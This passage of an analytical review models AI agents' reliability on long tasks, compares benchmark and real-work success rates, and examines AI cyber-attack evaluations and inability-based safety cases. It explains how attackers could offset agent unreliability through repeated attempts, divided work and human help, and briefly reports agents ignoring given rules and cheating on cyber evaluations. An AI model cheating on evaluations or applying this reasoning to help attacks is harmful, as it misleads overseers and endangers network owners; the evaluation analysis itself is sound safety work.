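Here k describes the hazard within a task, while the spread of Z describes how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can arise from any k of 0.6 or more, provided Z varies in the right way. If tasks of the same length are all equally hard, k is 0.6 and the hazard falls during the task. If they differ in difficulty, k could be 1 or 2 and the overall curve would be identical, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. In a simulation with a constant hazard within each task and large differences between tasks, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical value for agents.

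The same rule holds for METR's logistic curve, with β in place of the fitted shape. If β is below 1, the hazard can be falling, constant or rising. If β equals 1, it can be constant or rising. If β is above 1, it can only be rising within the model. METR's published figures are enough to check which case applies, since β exceeds 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, so its curve allows all three kinds of hazard.

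### What repeated runs can show

The missing information is how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao gets it from pass^2, which is higher when an agent always solves the same tasks. If the runs are independent given the task, the probability that two of them both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is also the probability of completing a single task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With k = 1, completing a four-hour task twice is exactly as likely as completing an eight-hour task once. If the hazard rises during a task, the second four hours of an eight-hour task are riskier than the first four, so two fresh four-hour runs are more likely to both succeed than one eight-hour run is to succeed. If the hazard falls, the eight-hour run is more likely to succeed.

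An agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon and β = 0.8 completes 64% of four-hour tasks in a single run, whatever the value of k.

| Hazard within a task | Both of two 4-hour runs succeed | Single task with the same success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 47% | 9.5 hours |
| Constant, k = 1 | 50% | 8 hours |
| Rising, k = 2 | 57% | 5.7 hours |

Under the Weibull model, the pass^2 curve on METR's chart, which has a logarithmic time axis, is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings of human time. The hazard is falling if the shift is more than one doubling and rising if it is less. If the overall curve is logistic, we can test whether the hazard rises or falls without assuming the Weibull form. A shift reliably below one doubling then means that the average hazard rises at some point.

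Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, about 41,600 for TH1.0 and 24,000 for TH1.1. No model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above one in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs give no evidence of a falling hazard. They don't rule one out, however, and many of the intervals are wide.

Some evidence suggests that the hazard rises during a task for the more capable models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's analysis. GPT-5's estimate on the older suite was 0.30, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54. At that value, succeeding twice at a four-hour task is about as likely as succeeding once at a task of just under five hours. The table counts the models whose whole interval was below one.

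| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not testable | 0 of 6 |

The second row matters because runs launched together may share a fault, such as a server failure that causes several runs of the same task to fail. Their results then agree more often than the model predicts, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids this problem unless the fault persists across batches.

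The TH1.1 result disappears when tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times are analysed separately. This may be partly because smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the typical estimate also changes. Across all the models that could be tested, the median 1/k was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98, practically a constant hazard, with estimated times. Combining the two kinds of task may have produced part of the apparent rise in hazard, and errors in the human times are another possible explanation, but Zhao could not establish either.

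Two other findings support the observation that an agent's runs of the same task tend to agree. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of repeated runs in METR's data and found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets, compared with about 60% if outcomes were independent. Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which four runs all succeed half of the time. It was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas a constant hazard in Zhao's model would make it four times shorter.

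### Is a longer task a shorter one continued?

Zhao's test can reveal a rising hazard within a task only if an eight-hour task behaves like a four-hour task that goes on for another four hours. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption because it treats the short task as the beginning of the long one. It can't be tested with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths.

The prefix assumption is doubtful for software. An eight-hour repair may involve a larger program and a less obvious fault than a shorter one, so the agent could be more likely to fail from the first minute onward. Without the assumption, k above 1 means only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows more than proportionally with the time a human needs. An error rate that rises steadily during the work would produce the same numbers.

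Splitting an eight-hour job into two fresh runs with a good handover would help if agents get worse as they work, but much less if long jobs are simply harder throughout. The controlled experiments provide more direct evidence about which explanation is right. Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy per step fall in a task whose steps were all equally hard, and Hou and colleagues got better results by splitting a long calculation, but both used artificial tasks. To settle the question for METR's kind of work, researchers would have to cut one task at several points, run every version repeatedly and perhaps insert errors to see whether agents recover.

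The result also assumes that differences in difficulty between tasks are equally large at every length, and that METR's decisions about which tasks to run again don't depend on how hard they are. If harder long tasks got more runs, the estimate could be wrong. The result also assumes a logistic shape, which fits poorly with the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. Most of the intervals stayed below one when Zhao dropped all tasks shorter than eight minutes, but this removed only part of that stretch.

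It is equally uncertain whether the runs are independent. Zhao tested whether runs in the same batch were too similar and found no sign of it, but the test would detect a true excess correlation of 0.1 in at most 13% of cases. Only a much larger correlation, at least 0.26 for TH1.1 and 0.57 for TH1.0, would bring one of the capable models' estimates up to a constant hazard. Errors in human times, however, could make the evidence for a rising hazard look weaker than it is. If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimated shift will be too large.

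The work is also a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding and drafted the text. The proof that a horizon curve can't reveal the hazard rests on well-known results in survival analysis, so it is better supported than the reanalysis. Zhao's procedure also differs from METR's and gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 132 minutes on the older suite, less than half of METR's 289. Zhao's curve implies an 80% horizon of 33 minutes, much closer to METR's 27, so the two sets of estimates differ mainly on the longer tasks.

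### Horizons at high reliability

Many jobs require a success rate far above 50%. Marcus objects that no data exist for 95% or 99%. Such data would be hard to collect. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time at a given length, an evaluator would need it to complete 299 different tasks of that length without failing. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. Faulty tasks also limit the success rate an agent can achieve. If the scoring program rejects correct work on 2% of a suite's tasks, no agent can reach 99% without cheating.

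Researchers therefore have to extrapolate, and the result depends on which curve they choose. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, although the two fit the data almost equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

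The choice of hazard model also affects forecasts. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about six doublings later. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the delay is about ten doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the delay is about three and a half years with the constant hazard and six years with the Weibull. If they double every four months, the delays are about two years and three and a half years. These estimates assume that the shape of the curve stays the same as models improve. Ord shows that this assumption is equivalent to cutting the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task, since that stretches all horizons equally. The similar doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons in 2025 supported the assumption, but the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fit it less well.

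The 80% horizon can mean the task length at which an agent's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%, or the length at which its success rate on a typical task is 80%. In February 2026, according to Zhao, Jonas Moss fitted a model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty, and found that the two horizons differ by about a factor of ten.

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is eight hours and its success on typical tasks follows a steep curve with β = 2. It would then complete typical four-hour tasks 80% of the time. But suppose only a third of tasks are typical. Another third are as easy for the agent as typical tasks an eighth as long, and the rest are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long. The 50% horizon averaged over all tasks is still eight hours, but the 80% horizon is only 70 minutes, because the agent often fails the hard tasks even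 when they are short.

The average, 70 minutes, is the more useful figure for someone who gives an agent whatever work comes in, but a user who can recognise a typical task can rely on the agent for tasks that take a human four hours, at the same success rate. Repeated runs agree closely, which makes such selection more promising, because a few trial runs of a recurring task can show whether the agent nearly always completes it.

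## How well test results carry over to real work

METR calculates time horizons from tasks it selected and can score. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing how often agents succeed at tasks that the companies' staff give them. These success rates imply far shorter horizons than the benchmarks do, although the two kinds of data differ in how they count human time, success and help.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

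OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers tasks that research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success generally rose over the period, but in the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

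A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, extends the series to October and estimates success rates for agents working on their own.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

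The bottom two rows come from a logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two success rates with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but it is much less certain because it lies far below the shortest tasks in the table. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon for that month would be 28 minutes instead of 16.

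Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and evaluating models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers broader categories of work between August and October, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

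### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google released success rates for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam estimates the benchmark horizons by extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score of model ability. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled about every five ECI points. The extrapolation gives horizons of roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. Most of this gap doesn't depend on the extrapolation. In METR's chart, as Naam describes it, Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and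 27 times Google's.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated benchmark, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. The table above also shows slower growth than on benchmarks at 80% success, but at 50% success the horizon grew almost as fast. Claims about how fast real-work horizons grow therefore need to include the success rate.

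### What could explain the gap

METR and OpenAI may be basing their task times on different people. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a contractor. OpenAI says only that it estimated how long a human would take. If its estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, they would be much shorter for the same task. Naam acknowledges this and puts the difference at up to tenfold. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps of 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. Timing newcomers and insiders on the same tasks would show the true ratio, which can't be determined from the published success rates.

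Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete. If 15% of tasks are impossible or too ambiguous, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and β = 0.8 on solvable tasks, including the unsolvable ones cuts the 80% horizon from 85 minutes to 15, but the 50% horizon only to about five hours. Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an upward correction for such tasks and for faulty tools. He says the uncertainty about this correction does not change his main conclusions.

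Neither explanation accounts for the horizon's slow growth. If insiders always work ten times as fast as newcomers, or if the share of impossible tasks stays the same, the horizon is shorter by the same factor in March as in October. The gap could widen only if something changed during the year.

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure, but by August they also did much more monitoring and gave much more technical help. OpenAI reports that staff increasingly hand over longer and higher-level work. If tasks of the same estimated length became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. But staff may also have learnt which tasks agents do well. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that its figures partly depend on what people delegate.

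A change in the mix of tasks could explain some of the 23-point rise in the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, but probably not all of it. As a rough guide, if the success rate for each kind of task stayed constant, moving a tenth of all tasks from the worst kind (25%) to the best (79%) would raise the average by 5.4 points. To produce the whole rise, 43% of tasks would have had to move. OpenAI could check by recalculating the series with a fixed mix. That would not show whether tasks of the same kind had become harder, but rerunning a sample of March's tasks with October's agents would.

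OpenAI's way of judging success adds further uncertainty. METR's tasks come with a scoring method, whereas OpenAI uses a classifier to determine what happened afterwards, and some outcomes remain unknown. Suppose 20% of tasks have an unknown outcome and 46% of the rest succeed. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI could narrow this range by having researchers review some of the uncertain cases. Naam notes that OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so if September's series is joined to November's, an apparent change could come from the method alone.

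Human help is easier to account for. METR's agents work alone, so OpenAI's unaided success rates are the right ones to compare. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report had help, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate by more than half. But the unaided rates may be too low, because a researcher who corrects an agent takes away its chance to find the mistake itself. Researchers could measure this effect by not intervening in randomly chosen runs.

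A gap of this size fits METR's expectation that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will vary by several orders of magnitude. In other fields, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length. Agents with short horizons can still be useful. When OpenAI asked staff how much of their team they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%.

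Evidence is mixed on whether agents speed up research overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although agents are taking over some parts of the work. According to Naam, METR estimated that an internal index of model ability at Anthropic rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research was probably the main cause by October 2026. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

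### Two research projects of six days

Success rates for single tasks don't show how well an agent can run a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

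The first paper scored 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering, however, went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents' work lost most of its quality early. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, concluded that no good detector could exist and never revised that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

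The agents then spent days polishing weak findings. An AI reviewer that was given only the draft never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a subagent whose context didn't include the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

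The decisive mistakes came in the first tenth of the run, and the later work was often competent but built on them. A test of accuracy per step could therefore show little decline in a project that had already failed.

The agents got worse at following instructions as the runs went on. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction, but the faulty harness also erased context by resetting the sessions, 14 times in one run and five in the other. Because both runs failed in the same ways, they doubt that the resets mattered much. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence for this, and the run with 14 resets produced the lower-graded paper.

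The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the harness had caused the failures. This agent found a real dataset, but it made no new contribution and again ran experiments too small to settle the question. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing.

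The grades warrant some caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative results. And because the original authors had worked on their papers for months, the comparison doesn't show what a person could have done in six days. Still, the weakness fits Kinniment and colleagues' finding that models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

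### Where tests are easier or harder than work

Several features of benchmarks probably make agents look better than they would on real work, and others make them look worse. The evidence gives a rough idea of how large some of these effects are.

| Feature of many tests | Compared with real work | Evidence on the size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is complete and fixed from the start | Easier | Models did 39% worse when a user revealed a request in parts |
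| Software can check the result | Easier | Agents did all the engineering in two research projects, but reviewers rejected both papers |
| Files preserve the agent's progress | Easier | Saved files raised success by 56 points in software repairs cut at a late stage |
| Nothing interrupts the task | Easier | Unrelated browsing between two halves of a task cut o4-mini's success from 46% to 21% and GPT-4.1's from 44% to 3% |
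| The agent can't ask for help | Harder | More than half of OpenAI's successful 4–8-hour tasks involved an intervention |
| A strict limit ends the run | Harder | More than 90% of failed runs in CompAct-Bench ran out of actions |

Adding or multiplying these figures would be wrong because they come from different models and tasks. Most also mix two effects. For example, the interruption figures include the harm done by added text. The 39% loss comes from short conversations with older models, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a goal changes three days into a project.

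The effect of automatic checking is the hardest to measure, because work that software can check usually differs from other work in other ways too. Kirgis and colleagues report that a similar agent, based on the older Claude Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app on its own. Building an app is also a long project, but an agent can see whether the app runs, while no program could check whether the research agents' papers were any good. TechRadar reports a related problem at OpenAI, where work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must work hard to correct. A direct test would give agents the same task with and without access to the scoring program.

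The value of being able to ask for help is also uncertain. The OpenAI figure is only an upper limit on that value for those tasks, because some of the runs that succeeded with help would have succeeded anyway.

Strict time limits affect results only if an agent would make good use of more time. They probably caused some of the failures in CompAct-Bench, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents an extra day, it made little difference because the agents kept refining the same approaches. Some agents also stop before their time runs out. On PostTrainBench, the operators had to prompt GPT-5.5 by hand to continue each time it did.

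## From measured decline to operational risk

People sometimes find agents' failures on long tasks reassuring. They reason that even if a new model can do every part of a cyberattack, an agent that breaks down after fifteen steps can't carry out the whole attack. This reasoning can become part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a template for what it calls "inability" arguments, which try to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

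If the inability rests on failure in long runs, the argument needs six premises:

1. A serious attack takes dozens of steps, and each step depends on the ones before it.
2. Agents rarely get through that many steps in one run.
3. A mistake ends the run, because the agent can't undo it.
4. An attacker can't make up for failed runs by repeating them or dividing the work.
5. Nobody skilled helps the agent.
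6. The attacker's harness and budget are no better than the tester's.

The claim about dozens of steps is plausible. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. Whether agents can complete that many steps must be measured, and the answer changed during 2026. The last three premises are about the attacker's circumstances rather than the model, so a tester can easily assume them without noticing.

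### One success or ten

One of AISI's tests has 32 steps. Under the geometric baseline, an agent with per-step reliability r completes all of them with probability r^32.

| Per-step reliability | One run succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 3% | 29% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 88% | practically 0 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 97% | practically 100% | 73% |

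An agent with a reliability of 0.95 fails four runs out of five, so no company could sell its work as a dependable service. Yet over ten independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.806^10). Pass^k is the relevant measure for a service that promises results every time, but an attacker who needs only one success and loses little by failing depends on pass@k, which can be high long before pass^k is.

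Some evaluators already score misuse this way. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) counts how often agents succeed at least once in three attempts, with a limit of 150 or 500 steps depending on the task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models, reports both this kind of score and average success rates. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in one suite at least once. On another suite, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap between 20 of 22 and 59% may come from the difference in scoring.

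Repeating a run is cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs would cost about $12 to $850.

But the 88% holds only if attempts are independent, and an agent's runs of the same task tend to end the same way. Suppose the agent succeeds 39% of the time against half of all networks and never against the rest. Its average is still 19%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a randomly chosen network succeeds is only about 50%. Separately, if defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out each time, the 88% falls to 32%. An agent's failures on long tasks are therefore most reassuring when the attacker has one particular target, defenders watch it closely and a failed attempt gives the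 attacker away. They are much less reassuring when the attacker can accept any of many weakly defended targets.

### Repairs, divided work and human help

An agent that notices and repairs some of its mistakes gets further than its first attempts at each step would suggest. If it repairs a share q of them, its effective reliability is

r + (1 − r)q.

With r = 0.95 and q = 0.6, that comes to 0.98, which raises success over 32 steps from 19% to 52%. Mittal's agents rarely recovered, but they were mostly keeping accounts, where an agent gets no signal that a figure is wrong. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra computing power seems to help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The premise that mistakes end the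 run is therefore weak for technical mistakes in cybersecurity. It holds better for detection, because an agent can't take back an alarm once someone has acted on it.

Dividing the work helps even if the agent's reliability stays constant. For example, an agent might have a per-step reliability of 0.95 and a total limit of 160 steps.

| How the 160 steps are used | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---:|
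| Five attempts at all 32 steps | 66% |
| Five attempts at each half | 89% |
| Five attempts at each quarter | 98% |

The gain comes from keeping finished parts, so that a mistake in the last quarter doesn't mean redoing the first three quarters. This requires a reliable way to tell whether a part has worked and an accurate handover to the next attempt. If the handover summary omits something important, some of the gain is lost, as the compaction experiments showed. If reliability also declines within a run, fresh attempts at shorter parts help more than the table suggests.

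A little human help can make a large difference when one step is much harder than the others. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time on each of 31 steps and 20% of the time on the remaining one completes the job 11% of the time. If a person does the hard step, the figure is 53%. Evaluations of autonomous agents don't measure this gain. Human help also matters for how developers define danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by risk, lists two conditions for its highest cyber level. One is that a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without human intervention", and the other is that it plans and carries out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model that needs a person for one step in 32 could meet neither condition and still do nearly all the work.

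### A simulated company network

A cyber range is an artificial network in which people or agents can practise attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

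AISI records how many steps each run completes and plots the average against the tokens used so far. The token axis is logarithmic, according to The Decoder, so a line that climbs steadily means each further step takes more tokens than the one before.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 6 completions in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance (the 95% intervals are 11–60% and 31–83%). But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

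By July, closed models were no longer the only ones to have completed the attack. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had scheduled for open release. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

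These ranges are easier than many real networks because they have planted weaknesses, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes from the first Mythos Preview result that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but does not conclude that it could beat good defences.

### Whether step counts predicted the completions

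Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps, but that average doesn't determine how often it completed the whole attack. If every run had stopped at step 16, the completion rate would be zero. If half the runs had failed immediately and the other half had finished, the average would still be 16, but the completion rate would be 50%.

Constant reliability gives an estimate between these extremes. If a run stops at its first unrepaired mistake, the average number of completed steps is

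r(1 − r^32) / (1 − r).

An average of 16 steps requires r to be about 0.953, which implies that 22% of runs should finish. The next table shows the same calculation for the other models, assuming that the two best completion counts, 6 and 7 out of 10, belong to the American models that averaged 28.5 steps.

| Model | Average steps | Estimated completions | Actual completions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
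| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The estimate is too high every time. Any one of the gaps could be chance, but they all go in the same direction, so runs probably got stuck at particularly hard steps or ran out of tokens. Still, a forecaster who had used Opus 4.6's average would have expected completions soon, because the estimate already gave that model a one-in-five chance of finishing, but could not have predicted how often the next model would finish.

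Looking only at completions would have been more misleading. If an agent completes none of ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker with that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. An evaluator would need about 300 runs without a success to show that the rate is below 1%. At $85 each, those runs would cost about $25,000, which an institute or a large developer could afford.

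Pass@k and pass^k can be far apart for these completions. With 3 successes in 10, the usual formula gives a 71% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) and a 1% chance that all three do (pass^3). With 6 successes in 10, the chances are 97% and 17%.

A stalled run doesn't show why the agent stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then made little further progress. AISI points out that the agent may have lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain planning over a long run. Fresh runs that start from a correct state just past the stalled step could help identify the cause. If the agent completes the remaining steps, one hard step was responsible. If it stalls again after another eleven steps, difficulty with long runs is the more likely cause. In its first attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, Mythos Preview got stuck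 in the ordinary office network, so AISI could draw no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Token budgets and cyber time horizons

The premise that an attacker has no better harness or budget than the tester is the easiest to check, because evaluators can raise their own limits. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no completions and might have concluded that agents could not complete the attack.

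In AISI's suite of smaller cyber tasks, about 8% were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In earlier work with Irregular, AISI found that newer models kept improving at high budgets while older ones gained less. The number of tokens an agent needs also grows roughly in proportion to the time a human expert needs. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting curve looks just like a decline in ability as tasks get longer.

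AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks, but at an 80% success rate, while METR's main figures use 50%. In AISI's standard test, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

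It is hard to say how far they exceeded them, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

The token budget affects both the horizon and how fast it grows. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure involves some extrapolation because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. A forecast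 based on a single budget can therefore be wrong about both current ability and how fast it is improving.

Some errors make agents look stronger than they are. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some recorded successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test. Progress is also uneven. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

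### A harder network

The Last Ones had a planted route through the network, so it did not test whether agents could succeed without one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a range with stronger protections and no such route. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish (an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth) and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

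Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. In this setting, pass@k and pass^k are now nearly equal, and repeated attempts no longer matter much. The observed success rate rose from zero to 100% in one generation of models, which a forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol's completions would not have predicted.

The runs were also long. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, probably its fastest run. The range had taken five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

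Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, no defence team was watching, and an error in the network's configuration gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks today, did not rely on cloud services. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

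AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. Both judgements can be true. The test shows that the best agents can now complete long operations on a network that nobody is actively defending, even one with strong protections. It did not measure how they would do against people who respond.

Safety arguments based on a model's inability to do something also hold only for a short time. AISI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released.

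### Accidents in long runs

An agent can cause an accident with a single harmful act, such as deleting the wrong files or publishing something confidential, whereas misuse requires it to succeed at a long task. The probability of an accident therefore grows with the number of steps in the run, whether or not the agent finishes its job.

If every step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful act, the chance of at least one in N steps is

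1 − 0.9999^N.

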